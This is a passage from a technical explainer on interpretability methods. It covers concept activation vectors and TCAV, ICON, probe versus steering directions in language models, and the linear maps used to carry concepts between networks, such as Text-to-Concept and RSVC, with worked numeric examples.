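A CAV for one concept may also separate examples of another, in which case the two are entangled. Nicolson and colleagues deliberately produced entanglement by training networks on three versions of the Elements dataset. In the first version, colours and shapes were unrelated. In the second, only triangles could be red, but they could also have other colours. In the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first network and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

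CAVs for mutually exclusive concepts, such as red and blue, often had negative cosine similarities. A vector named "red" may therefore also encode "not blue" and "not green", and any of these could produce a high TCAV score for red.

Nicolson and colleagues then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". In the first network, only stripes and triangles had high scores across several layers, but in the second, red did too. The network recognised all 2,374 images with striped triangles in the test set of 5,000, so they think it unlikely that it used colour. They conclude that the high score for red is an artefact of the entangled CAVs.

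That is plausible, but perfect accuracy doesn't prove it. In the second version, every red shape is a triangle, so the network could have used red as additional evidence and still recognised triangles of other colours. A better test would be to show the network red striped squares, which were never in its training data, and see whether the output for "striped triangles" rises.

### A melanoma classifier

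Nicolson and colleagues applied these checks to a ResNet-50 that they had trained to recognise melanoma, with a validation AUROC of 0.91. They based their analysis on an earlier study that used CAVs for skin cancer. Experts had labelled the medical signs, such as irregular streaks or irregular blood vessels. The researchers labelled three features that should not matter: rulers, dark corners and dark borders.

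The CAVs for the medical signs were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate when trained against random skin images. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent when the researchers instead used images in which the experts had marked the sign as absent. Both sets of CAVs gave similar TCAV scores, and these looked convincing. Many scores agreed across layers, and the irregular versions of the signs raised the melanoma output, as a doctor would expect.

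The similarities between the CAVs were evidence against this reading. In the more accurate set, the CAV for regular blood vessels had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular blood vessels, and zero or negative similarities with all the others. Vectors for opposite signs would be expected to be among the least similar. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that both CAVs point away from the same pictures, those without visible vessels, so both partly represent the presence of vessels. The pattern disappeared when random pictures were used for contrast. They conclude that neither set of CAVs can give meaningful TCAV scores for the medical signs, because one set is too inaccurate and the other does not represent the signs its vectors are named after.

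A similarity of 0.11 is small, so the evidence for this explanation is limited. But the case shows that scores can be consistent across layers and agree with medical knowledge even when the vectors are barely better than chance. A relative CAV that separates irregular blood vessels from regular ones would remove the part the two concepts share.

The CAVs for rulers, corners and borders were 80 to 90 per cent accurate. The CAV for dark borders had most of its weight at the top of the picture, so the researchers randomly flipped the example images, which made the CAVs for all three features more accurate. The result for rulers remained unclear, because rulers appeared to raise the melanoma output in one layer and lower it in another, and the accuracies of the two CAVs differed by less than one percentage point.

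### Analysing concepts together

Rane and colleagues argue that methods such as TCAV and probes produce false positives because they analyse each concept separately. Suppose a layer represents a patient's sex and nothing else, and the correlation between sex and income in the data is 0.6. A regression of the layer's activations on income alone would explain 0.6² = 36 per cent of their variance, so an analyst might conclude that the network represents income. A regression on both sex and income would show that income explains no additional variance.

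Their method, ICON, estimates how much of a layer's variance each concept explains when the analysis also takes account of the other concepts and the outcome, such as the diagnosis. It has two steps:

1. Partial least squares combines the concept labels and the outcome into a set of uncorrelated components that are present in the activations.
2. ICON measures how much of the layer's variance each component explains and divides this among the original concepts. Any variance that several concepts share goes to the one that contributes most.

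In the example, sex would receive the shared 36 per cent and income would receive nothing. ICON also reports the share of variance that none of the labels explains. A large unexplained share may mean that the list lacks an important concept, or that the layer encodes some of the listed concepts non-linearly.

#### Tests with known answers

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on networks trained with simulated images, where they could change each concept directly and measure its true importance. On an error scale from 0 (exact recovery) to 1 (complete disagreement), ICON scored 0.22 in the last hidden layer, and the best of seven other methods scored 0.39. They also included concepts that had no influence on the networks but were correlated with ones that did. When they raised this correlation from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to these concepts grew by a factor of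 8 to 12, while the importance that ICON assigned grew by a factor of at most 1.2.

In the second test, they trained ten classifiers on photographs of skin lesions and added the outline of a microscope lens to between 0 and 90 per cent of the melanoma images. Classifiers trained on a higher share of outlined melanoma images relied more on the outline, and the importance that ICON assigned to it rose accordingly, from about 0 to 43 per cent at the output.

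The researchers tested the classifier trained on images without the outline on several sets of images in which the outline's correlation with melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON correctly gave the outline less than 1 per cent of the importance in the classifier's last two layers, while linear probes gave it up to 12 per cent. The network did represent melanoma, so when the outline nearly always accompanied melanoma, a probe could predict the outline from that representation. A probe can therefore find a shortcut that exists only in the test images.

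ICON also found the outline in the early layers of this classifier, which had not learned the shortcut, because the outline was visible in the images. The outline disappeared from the later layers, whereas it remained important up to the output in a classifier that had learned the shortcut. Finding that a concept persists into the later layers is therefore better evidence that a classifier uses it than finding it in any one layer.

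#### What ICON can miss

ICON's rule for shared variance can also produce mistakes. If a network used both sex and income, ICON would attribute the shared part to whichever contributed more and understate the other. If nobody had labelled sex, ICON could attribute sex's share to income. This mistake would not be visible in the unexplained share, because income would explain part of the variance. ICON also measures the variance of the activations rather than the response of the output, so an intervention is still needed to confirm its results.

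For real medical questions, the correct answer is usually unknown. Rane and colleagues trained a network to identify binge drinkers from brain scans of middle-aged and older people. Its accuracy was 60 per cent, where chance is 50. ICON indicated that the network was using sex as a shortcut, while the results from linear probes were ambiguous. One useful follow-up would be to retrain the network on equal numbers of men and women in each group.

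### Detecting a concept and changing it

The normal of a classifier is the vector that best separates two groups of activations, which may not be the vector along which the groups differ. Haufe and colleagues (2014), who studied linear models of brain recordings, call the first vector a filter and the second a pattern. The two point in different directions when the noise in different measurements is correlated.

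Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first responds to both stripes and brightness, and the second only to brightness.

| Photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1 − neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, dark | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Plain, bright | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Striped, dark | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Striped, bright | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Neuron 1 alone can't separate the striped photographs from the plain ones, since the plain bright one and the striped dark one both have a value of 3. Subtracting neuron 2 removes the effect of brightness and separates them perfectly, so the filter is (1, −1). But the striped photographs average (4, 2) and the plain ones (2, 2), so the mean difference is (2, 0). The filter gives neuron 2 a large weight although stripes have no effect on that neuron.

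Haufe and colleagues showed that multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix of the activations gives the pattern. Here the variances of the two neurons are 2 and 1, and their covariance is 1. Multiplying the filter (1, −1) by this matrix gives (2 × 1 + 1 × (−1), 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) = (1, 0). This pattern points in the same direction as the mean difference.

TCAV uses the filter as if it were the pattern, so it can miss a concept's effect or report an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose the "zebra" logit is neuron 1 + neuron 2. Adding stripes to a photograph without changing its brightness raises the logit by 2. But a step along the filter raises neuron 1 and lowers neuron 2 by the same amount, so the sensitivity is zero for every photograph and the TCAV score is 0. Now suppose the logit is −1 × neuron 2, so it depends only on darkness. A step along the filter raises the logit, and the TCAV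 score is 1 even though stripes have no effect. If TCAV used the mean difference instead of the CAV, the sensitivity would correctly be positive in the first case and zero in the second.

Some researchers therefore use the mean difference, or a closely related vector, as the CAV, but this vector can include features other than the concept. If the striped photographs were brighter than the plain ones by 1 on average, the mean difference would be (3, 1) and would include brightness, while the filter would still be (1, −1). This may be why a CAV based on covariances also produced false positives in Rane and colleagues' tests, where it gave an importance of about 9 per cent to a timestamp that had never appeared in training.

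#### Measurements in language models

The example doesn't settle which vector works better for changing a real network's output, because that depends on the later layers. If they computed neuron 1 − neuron 2, a step along the filter would have a larger effect than an equally long step along the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this in three language models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, for truthfulness and positive sentiment. They compared a whole range of vectors:

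w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the mean difference, Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class, and I is the identity matrix. In the example with stripes, w(λ) points along (1 + λ, −1). This direction approaches the filter (1, −1) as λ approaches 0, is (2, −1) at λ = 1, and approaches the direction of the mean difference as λ grows.

For each vector, Sadeghi and Becker measured how well it detected the concept in new texts and how strongly adding it to the activations changed the model's output. For truthfulness, they measured this steering effect as the change in the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one. For sentiment, they used the change in the odds of positive rather than negative words. Adding a vector at greater strength usually has a larger effect, so they compared the vectors at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences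 by the same amount.

The best vectors for detection, found when λ was near the average variance within the classes, had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The best vectors for steering were always closer to the mean difference than the best vectors for detection were. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21 to 64 per cent of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, it had 99 to 111 per cent, and vectors between the two steered 27 to 56 per cent better than the mean difference.

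The result for sentiment depended on the texts, however. In the main experiment, the probe read up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the start of a closing sentence. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison with the same texts for both. The table gives the steering effect as a share of the mean difference's effect, with λ equal to the average variance within the classes:

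| Concept | Model | Different texts | Same texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 |

With matched texts, sentiment looks much more like truthfulness. The exception is now truthfulness in Gemma, where this vector steers better than the mean difference, mainly because the mean difference had only about a third of its earlier effect there after the researchers removed an instruction from the prompt. Even there, the best steering vectors were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, so it is much more reliable than any particular percentage.

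Geometry explains most of the difference. In the main experiment, the cosine similarity between the vector at this λ and the mean difference was only 0.25 to 0.46, so most of a push along the vector went in other directions. When Sadeghi and Becker matched pushes along the two for how much they disturbed unrelated text, the push along the vector was only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. If the output responds only to the part of the push that lies along the mean difference, the vector should have 33 to 63 per cent of the mean difference's effect, which roughly matches many of the measurements.

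The study covers only three models and vectors from this formula, whereas most researchers train their probes by logistic regression. A change in a model's preference for true answers also doesn't mean that it gives more of them. But the results are a good reason to test a probe's vector before using it for steering. They also matter for transfer between networks by a linear map, because a vector that detects a concept has to be transformed differently from one that changes it.

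## Carrying a concept between networks with a linear map

If a linear map can predict one network's activations from another's, an analyst can use it to translate a concept vector from one network to the other. In this section, a concept is whatever a vector in a network's activation space represents, whether the vector came from labelled examples, a factorisation or a piece of text.

### Fitting and testing the map

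Suppose an analyst has a stripe vector for network A and wants one for network B. She chooses a layer in each network, runs the same inputs through both and records the activations, h_A and h_B. Then she finds the matrix M and the constant vector b that minimise

Σ ‖h_B − (M h_A + b)‖²

where the sum runs over the inputs. M has one row for each neuron in B's layer and one column for each neuron in A's, so the layers can have different widths. Each row is an ordinary regression that predicts one of B's neurons from all of A's. The fit needs no labels for stripes, so one map serves for any number of concepts.

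As a simple case, suppose each layer has two neurons, and B's first activation is always twice A's while its second is always half of A's. Then b is zero and M = diag(2, 1/2), the matrix with 2 and 1/2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A photograph with activations (3, 1) in A has (6, 0.5) in B. Two networks can differ in this way and still compute the same output. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and its constant doubles its activation, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the effect.

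The analyst must also choose which layers to pair. Sadeghi and Becker used layers at the same relative depth, a little under halfway through each model. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fixed a layer in the smaller of two models and searched the larger one for the layer whose activations had the strongest linear correlation with those of the fixed layer.

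Researchers usually test a map by its R-squared on held-out inputs, but the result depends on which inputs they choose. Sadeghi and Becker fitted maps between three language models on 12,800 neutral texts. R-squared was between 0.48 and 0.70 on other neutral texts, depending on the pair of models, but only 0.13 to 0.47 on the texts they used to study truthfulness and sentiment. A map with a high R-squared can still fail to carry a concept, because R-squared weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. If stripes account for 1 per cent of the variance, a map can miss them completely and still reach 0.99.

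A second test, called stitching, passes the mapped activations to B's remaining layers and measures how well the combined model performs. Chen and colleagues did this with pairs of language models, measuring the loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. GPT-2 small had a loss of 3.07 and GPT-2 medium 2.77. When the early layers of the small model fed the later layers of the medium one, the loss was 3.08, about the same as for the small model alone. For Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, the combined model had a loss of 3.28, which was worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36).

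### Ridge, lasso and orthogonal maps

Ridge regression is the common choice, but it shrinks some directions more than others. Along a principal axis of A's activations with variance e, it multiplies the fitted effect by ne/(ne + α), where n is the number of inputs and α is the strength of the penalty. If α equals n, an axis with variance 9 keeps 90 per cent of its effect, and one with variance 0.25 keeps only 20 per cent. A concept that A encodes along low-variance axes can therefore be much weaker in B than it should be.

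Lasso predicts each neuron in B from a short list of neurons in A, which shows whether neurons correspond almost one to one. It is a poor choice if B's axes are rotated relative to A's, because each neuron in B then depends on many in A.

An orthogonal map can only rotate or reflect the activations, so it preserves all lengths and angles. The best one, the Procrustes solution, comes from the matrix of covariances between B's neurons and A's. A singular value decomposition writes this matrix as USVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and S contains stretching factors. The Procrustes map drops S, leaving UVᵀ. In our example, if A's two activations are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, this matrix is diag(2, 1/2) and the best orthogonal map is the identity. It predicts (a₁, a₂) when B's activations are (2a₁, a₂/2), so its R-squared is 0.71, while least squares would reach 1. But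 an orthogonal map has fewer free parameters, which makes it less prone to overfitting, and it can't exaggerate or suppress a concept.

### Which features recur between networks

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, used lasso maps to test whether separately trained networks learn the same features. They trained four AlexNet-based networks on ImageNet, changing only the random starting weights. Each classified between 58.6 and 58.9 per cent of the validation images correctly.

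They first matched individual neurons, or individual channels in convolutional layers. For each channel in the first network, they found the channel in the second whose activations correlated with it most strongly. Some pairs matched almost perfectly. Other channels had no good match, and this was more common in the later convolutional layers. They repeated the search with mutual information, which also detects non-linear dependence, and got similar results.

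A channel that matches no single channel in the other network might still match a combination of several. Li and colleagues therefore fitted a linear map for each layer, with lasso penalties of various strengths. The table gives the share of channels whose best correlation was at most 0.5, and the map's average squared error on rescaled activations. With the strongest penalty, the error was about 0.5 in every layer.

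| Convolutional layer | Channels without a partner | Error, no penalty | Error, penalty of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.172 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.392 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.462 |
| 4 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.477 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.436 |

In the first two layers, the penalty hardly increased the error although it set most of the weights to zero. With a slightly stronger penalty in the first layer, the map used an average of 4.7 of the 96 channels to predict each channel in the other network. In the second layer, it used an average of 2.5 of 256. Li and colleagues conclude that some features recur reliably and others do not, and that small groups of channels in different networks can cover the same part of activation space with different individual vectors. For example, one network might use six channels to represent faces and another five. Researchers later found much the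 same in sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds.

The results for the last three layers are harder to interpret, because the maps were only slightly better than those under the strongest penalty. Either the networks had learned different things there, or the fitting had gone wrong. Problems with the fitting explain at least part of the result. In layer 5, the penalty reduced the error, which suggests that the map without a penalty had overfitted or had not finished training. Li and colleagues say that they don't fully understand the poor results.

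A 2022 post on an online forum proposed using the similarity between networks to make interpretation easier. Researchers could look for simple concepts in simple models, where they may be easier to find, and then carry them to more complex ones. The test case was two networks that compress and reconstruct pictures of clothing. In the smaller network, moving along one vector made a shoe taller. In the larger one, the vector for height also made the shoe brighter, and the researchers could not separate the two effects. They had found the vector separately in each network, using the same pair of altered pictures, so they had not yet carried the concept from one network to the other.

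The proposal also included a general method for carrying a concept from network A to network B. If a function c computes the concept from A's activations, and B's activations contain enough information to recover the input, then one can compute the concept from B's activations by recovering the input, running it through A and applying c. Nobody can do this exactly for a real network, but a linear map from B's activations to A's is a workable substitute for the first two steps.

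### The steering law and the probe law

Transferring a concept between networks with a linear map requires one rule for a vector that changes the concept and another for a vector that detects it. Chen and colleagues stated both rules in 2025, and Sadeghi and Becker named them the steering law and the probe law.

Suppose that adding δ_A to A's activations makes a photograph more striped. The activations that the map predicts for B then change from M h_A + b to M(h_A + δ_A) + b. The constant b cancels, so the change in B is

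δ_B = M δ_A

This is the steering law. It applies to any vector that represents a difference between activations, including the mean difference.

A probe w_A gives each photograph a score, w_A · h_A. To get the same score from B, we need to estimate A's activations from B's, which takes a second map fitted in the reverse direction, h_A ≈ N h_B + c. Substituting this into the score gives

w_A · h_A ≈ w_A · (N h_B + c) = (Nᵀ w_A) · h_B + w_A · c

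The probe for B is therefore w_B = Nᵀ w_A (the probe law), where Nᵀ is the transpose of the reverse map. The last term is the same for every photograph, so it shifts the threshold but doesn't affect the ranking or the AUROC.

In the example with M = diag(2, 1/2), the reverse map is N = diag(1/2, 2). The vector (1, 1) in network A becomes (2, 1/2) in B if it is a steering vector and (1/2, 2) if it is a probe. The cosine similarity between these two results is 2/4.25 ≈ 0.47. The table shows what happens when someone scores two photographs with the wrong vector.

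| Photograph | Activations in A | Score in A | Activations in B | Score in B, probe law | Score in B, steering law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | 4 | (6, 0.5) | 4 | 12.25 |
| 2 | (1, 4) | 5 | (2, 2) | 5 | 5 |

The probe law reproduces A's scores exactly. Scoring with the steering law reverses the ranking, because it gives the most weight to the neuron whose activations are already larger in B. Steering with the probe law is just as bad. Adding (1/2, 2) to B's activations corresponds to adding (1/4, 4) in A, which is almost entirely a change to the second neuron.

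Converting from metres to centimetres works in the same way. A length of 2 metres becomes 200 centimetres, while a price of £5 per metre becomes £0.05 per centimetre. A steering vector changes like the length, and a probe changes like the price.

The two laws agree when M is orthogonal. The inverse of an orthogonal matrix is its transpose, so N = Mᵀ and Nᵀ = M. The two laws also give the same direction if M is a rotation combined with equal stretching in all directions.

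#### When the reverse map is not the inverse

In practice, N is not the inverse of M. If the layers have different widths, M has no inverse. Even with equal widths, regression shrinks its predictions when the fit is imperfect. Suppose a neuron in A and one in B both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The best linear prediction of either from the other has a slope of 0.8, so a vector mapped from A to B and back keeps only 0.64 of its length.

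Sadeghi and Becker accept this and fit the two maps separately. Chen and colleagues train both maps together and penalise the round-trip error. With this training, round trips between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium barely changed the loss. Mapping the small model's activations to the medium model and back left the small model's loss at 3.07, and the opposite round trip raised the medium model's loss from 2.77 to 2.81.

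Chen and colleagues also carried whole sparse autoencoders from one model, A, to another, B. They mapped B's activations to A, ran A's autoencoder on them and mapped the reconstruction back to B. Since both maps are linear, this is equivalent to running a new autoencoder on B. The vectors that detect its features follow the probe law, and the vectors that reconstruct the activations follow the steering law. If A's layer has 512 neurons and B's has 768, all of these vectors lie within 512 dimensions of B's space, so the new autoencoder misses anything B represents outside them.

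#### Does the choice of law matter in real models?

As a control, Sadeghi and Becker also carried probes with the steering law, which is the wrong law for probes. They measured performance as AUROC above chance, and compared each carried probe with the target model's own probing performance. Probes carried into Gemma kept 86 to 91 per cent of that performance with the probe law, but at most 17 per cent with the steering law. Probes carried into LLaMA or Qwen with the steering law kept 62 to 87 per cent. The harm from using the wrong law therefore depends on the pair of models. One possible reason is that Gemma's activations vary far more in some directions than in others, as in the example above, so the steering law gives those directions too much weight.

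They also tried an orthogonal map for probes. It did about as well as the probe law with ridge maps in 10 of 12 cases, even though it can't stretch anything. The exceptions were sentiment probes carried into Gemma, where it kept 57 and 76 per cent. For steering with ridge maps, the steering law had a larger effect than the probe law in all 12 cases.

### What the laws imply for TCAV

The two laws also reveal a problem with TCAV inside a single network. TCAV multiplies the gradient of a class output by a CAV, and the result may depend on the coordinates in which a layer stores its activations.

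Suppose we replace a layer's activations h by r = M h + b, where M is invertible, and let the later layers undo the change before they do anything else. The network's output is the same for every input. Each entry of the gradient g is a change in the logit per unit of activation, like a price per metre, so the gradient follows the probe law and becomes (M⁻¹)ᵀg. The mean difference Δμ follows the steering law and becomes MΔμ. Their product is

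((M⁻¹)ᵀ g) · (M Δμ) = g · (M⁻¹ M Δμ) = g · Δμ

The sensitivity to the mean difference is therefore the same in any coordinates.

For a CAV w, the same boundary has the normal (M⁻¹)ᵀw in the new coordinates, because a classifier's weights are a probe. The product is now

((M⁻¹)ᵀ g) · ((M⁻¹)ᵀ w) = gᵀ (MᵀM)⁻¹ w

This equals the old sensitivity, g · w, for every gradient and CAV only if MᵀM is the identity matrix, which means that M is orthogonal.

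Suppose the "zebra" logit is 2a₁ − a₂, so its gradient is (2, −1), and the weights of the stripe classifier are (1, 1). The sensitivity is 2 − 1 = 1, and the TCAV score is 1. Rescaling the neurons with M = diag(2, 1/2) changes the gradient to (1, −2) and the classifier's normal to (1/2, 2). The sensitivity is then 0.5 − 4 = −3.5, and the TCAV score is 0. The network still computes the same function and the classifier still divides the photographs in the same way, but according to TCAV, stripes now lower the "zebra" output for every photograph. If the mean difference is (1, 1), it becomes (2, 1/2) after rescaling, and its sensitivity is still 2 − 1 = 1. Dividing the vectors by their lengths would change the sizes of the sensitivities but not their signs.

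The error arises because TCAV takes a vector that detects a concept and uses it as a direction of change, as in the earlier example of stripes and brightness. The derivation also shows that rescaling the neurons alone can change TCAV's answer.

The derivation assumes that the classifier finds the same boundary in both sets of coordinates. The discriminant formed by multiplying the mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix does this. Support vector machines and penalized logistic regression generally do not, because they limit the length of the weight vector, which depends on the coordinates. With these classifiers, rescaling can also move the boundary, adding to the differences.

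A difference between the TCAV scores of a ResNet and a vision transformer could come from scaling alone, because the two networks may scale their axes differently. One possible defence of TCAV is that a network's own coordinates are special, since Bau and colleagues found that rotating AlexNet's activations destroyed most of its concept detectors. But this finding supports only the choice of axes and gives no reason to think that different networks scale them alike.

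Using the mean difference in place of the CAV avoids this particular problem. So does multiplying the CAV by the covariance matrix of the activations, Σ, which turns a filter into a pattern. In the new coordinates the covariance matrix is MΣMᵀ, so the pattern Σw becomes

MΣMᵀ (M⁻¹)ᵀ w = M Σw

which is the steering law. With either remedy, the vector may still include more than stripes.

### Text-to-Concept: concept vectors from words

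Fitting a CAV requires example pictures. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, avoid this by taking the concept vector from a phrase and using a linear map to apply it in other networks. Their method relies on CLIP, a model from OpenAI with one encoder for images and another for text. Training on captioned pictures teaches the two encoders to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, so in CLIP's space, we can compare any phrase directly with any picture. The method extends this to image networks that never saw any text:

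1. Run the ImageNet training images through the network and through CLIP's image encoder, and fit a linear map from the network's activations to CLIP's.
2. Put a phrase such as "red food" into several templates, such as "a photo of red food", pass them through CLIP's text encoder and average the results. This gives a concept vector t.
3. For a new image, map the network's activations into CLIP's space and compute their cosine similarity with t.

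The linear map has to be fitted only once per network. After that, adding a concept requires only encoding a few phrases. As an informal check, Moayeri and colleagues looked at which ImageNet classes scored highest for a given phrase. American lobster was a top class for "red food", and the lobster pictures with the lowest scores showed uncooked lobsters, which are not red.

#### How well the maps fit

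Moayeri and colleagues fitted maps between many pairs of image networks. The networks included ResNets and vision transformers trained with labels, others trained without labels, adversarially trained ResNets, and several versions of CLIP. R-squared was above 0.6 for many pairs and was higher between networks with the same architecture or the same kind of training.

They also attached the target network's classifier to the mapped activations and divided the resulting accuracy by the target's usual accuracy. If a target is normally 75 per cent accurate and reaches 60 per cent with mapped activations, the retained accuracy is 0.8. Most image networks retained a high share of CLIP's accuracy when mapped to it, although CLIP had different training data and a different objective. Mapped activations from vision transformers trained with labels sometimes gave higher accuracy than the target's own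 activations. The classifier's accuracy then reflects the information in the source network's activations, so a high figure doesn't prove that the two networks represent images the same way.

Maps from CLIP to other networks retained less. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's narrower layer, since it is hard to predict many numbers from few. The maps fit well with only about a fifth of the ImageNet training images, and also with images from only a third of the classes. The second result is encouraging for concept transfer because it means the maps also work for kinds of objects absent from the fit.

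#### What the networks could recognise

The main test was zero-shot classification, in which a network sorts images into classes without labelled examples of them. The method encodes each class name as a text vector and picks the class whose vector is most similar to the mapped activations. The networks other than CLIP had about 25 million parameters and were trained only on ImageNet, which is roughly 0.3 per cent of the size of CLIP's training data. The CLIP model that supplied the text vectors had about 80 million parameters and served as a rough upper limit.

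Vision transformers trained without labels reached 85 per cent accuracy on a test with 17 broad categories of ImageNet images, such as salamanders, turtles and lizards. Networks of the other types were also often competitive with CLIP, and a few did better. They still classified pictures unlike those in ImageNet well, including small pixelated images and black-and-white photographs of clothes.

Most networks did only slightly better than chance at recognising handwritten digits or house numbers. The ResNet with adversarial training was about twice as accurate as the others on handwritten digits but still far below CLIP, which also did poorly. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the networks may not represent what distinguishes one digit from another, since this is of little use for ImageNet. The test can't separate this explanation from a failure of the map, which was also fitted on ImageNet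 images and may not carry distinctions that rarely occur there. Training an ordinary digit probe directly on each network's activations would help settle the question.

The networks did much better on textures, colours and shapes, scoring far above chance on all three, and most beat CLIP at recognising colours. However, the colour test had only 11 plain patches, one for each colour, so a single patch changes the accuracy by 9 percentage points. In another experiment, with photographs of objects, the method detected parts of objects most reliably and colours were among the attributes it detected least reliably, so a network that can name a plain orange patch may not be able to tell whether an animal is orange.

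These results show that the networks' activations contain the information in a form that a linear map can extract. They are weaker evidence that the networks organise images by these concepts, because the map was trained on CLIP's vectors for many images, and some of the accuracy may come from that training. McGrath and colleagues' chess study suggests repeating the procedure with an untrained network as a control, to see how much of the accuracy remains.

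Moayeri and colleagues also trained maps to classify ImageNet images correctly instead of predicting CLIP's activations. In a comparison on four networks, these maps were about 5 percentage points better on tasks related to ImageNet and 11 points worse on unrelated ones. Predicting all of CLIP's activations therefore seems better for an analyst who doesn't know in advance which concepts she will want.

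#### A bottleneck model without concept labels

Moayeri and colleagues also used text to replace the concept labels that a bottleneck model normally needs. They used a ResNet-50 to compute each image's similarity to 28 attributes, then trained a linear classifier to predict one of ten classes from these similarities. This classifier was 93.8 per cent accurate, compared with 94.5 per cent for one that used the true attribute labels.

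The similarities detected the attributes only moderately well, with an average AUROC of 0.8. Yet they predicted the class almost as well as the true attributes did, probably because their continuous values leaked extra information about the class. The model's explanations may still be useful for finding errors. In one case, it misclassified a truck as a ship, mainly because of the attribute "blue", which probably came from the sky in the picture.

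#### The score is a carried probe

Text-to-Concept follows the probe law, although Moayeri and colleagues don't present it in those terms. The concept vector t belongs to CLIP, and the map M runs from the network's activations h to CLIP's. M is therefore the reverse map in the probe law, and the carried probe is Mᵀt. If t has length 1, the cosine similarity is

score = t · (M h + b) / ‖M h + b‖ = [(Mᵀt) · h + t · b] / ‖M h + b‖

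The numerator is the carried probe's score plus a constant, t · b. The denominator is the length of the mapped activations, which varies between images.

In zero-shot classification, every class has the same denominator for a given image, so the predicted class is the one with the largest numerator. The method is therefore an ordinary linear classifier on the network's own activations, with weights Mᵀt and a constant t · b for each class.

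When we rank images by a single concept, the constant doesn't change the order of the numerators, but the denominator can change the ranking. If M = diag(2, 1/2), b = (0, 1) and t = (0.6, 0.8), then the carried probe is (1.2, 0.4) and the constant is 0.8.

| Image | Activations | Mapped activations | Probe plus constant | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (2, 2) | 2.8 | 0.99 |
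| 2 | (4, 2) | (8, 2) | 6.4 | 0.78 |

The second image has more of the concept than the first, so the probe ranks it higher. But it has even more of other features, which makes its cosine similarity to the concept lower than the first image's.

The probe law may also explain why another version of the method worked less well. Moayeri and colleagues tried fitting the map from CLIP to the network and using it to map the text vector into the network's own space for the comparison. They suggest that this was less effective because CLIP's layer is narrower than most of the others. But this version also takes the text vector, which detects a concept, and maps it by the rule for vectors that change a concept. That would harm the results even if the widths were equal.

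The same issue arises in their method for turning vectors into words. They sent an ImageNet classifier's weight vector for each class through the map to CLIP, then used GPT-2 to produce a word for it. For three networks, people judged the word relevant to pictures of the class in 92 to 95 per cent of cases. A class's weight vector is a probe, so they should have mapped it with the transpose of a map from CLIP to the network. The high success rate suggests that the two rules gave similar enough vectors, or that a relevant word is easy to produce. Decoding the same weight vectors under both rules would show which explanation is right.

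## Testing whether one network has another's concept

An analyst can transfer a stripe probe to a second network without knowing how well that network represents stripes. In 2025, Kondapaneni and colleagues presented a method for measuring this, RSVC (representational similarity via interpretable visual concepts), at the International Conference on Learning Representations. RSVC finds concepts in one network and tests how well a regression can predict each one from the other network's activations. In this section, a concept is a pattern that a factorisation finds in a network's activations for one class of images.

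### How RSVC works

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether network 2 has the concepts that network 1 has formed for bluejays. She would proceed as follows:

1. As in CRAFT, take images that network 1 classifies as bluejays and cut each into patches, here 16 squares. Kondapaneni and colleagues used 100 images per network.
2. Run the patches through network 1 and factorise one layer's activations into 10 concepts, A₁ ≈ U₁W₁. For ViTs, whose activations can be negative, the concept vectors in W₁ may have negative entries, but the coefficients in U₁ may not.
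3. Add the images that network 2 classifies as bluejays, and recompute U₁ for the combined set while keeping W₁ fixed.
4. Run the same patches through network 2 and fit a lasso regression that predicts U₁ from A₂.
5. On held-out images, correlate the predicted coefficients of each concept with the actual ones.

The regression finds the matrix V that minimises

(1/n) ‖A₂V − U₁‖² + λ‖V‖₁

where n is the number of patches, ‖V‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and λ is 0.1. Before fitting, the analyst rescales every neuron and every concept to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The product A₂V contains the predicted coefficients, and the similarity score of a concept is the Pearson correlation between its predicted and actual columns.

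Lasso shrinks the predictions, but this does not in itself lower the score, because correlation ignores scale. To test whether network 1 has network 2's concepts, the analyst swaps the networks and repeats the procedure.

RSVC is closely related to the probe law. If a concept's coefficient were a probe's score, w₁ · h₁, the analyst could fit a least-squares map N from network 2's activations to network 1's and use Nᵀw₁ as the probe on network 2. Predicting the score directly from network 2's activations by least squares gives the same vector. RSVC's lasso penalty and its rule that coefficients can't be negative change the result somewhat, but it is still a probe on network 2 for a concept found in network 1.

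#### Why not just match the two lists?

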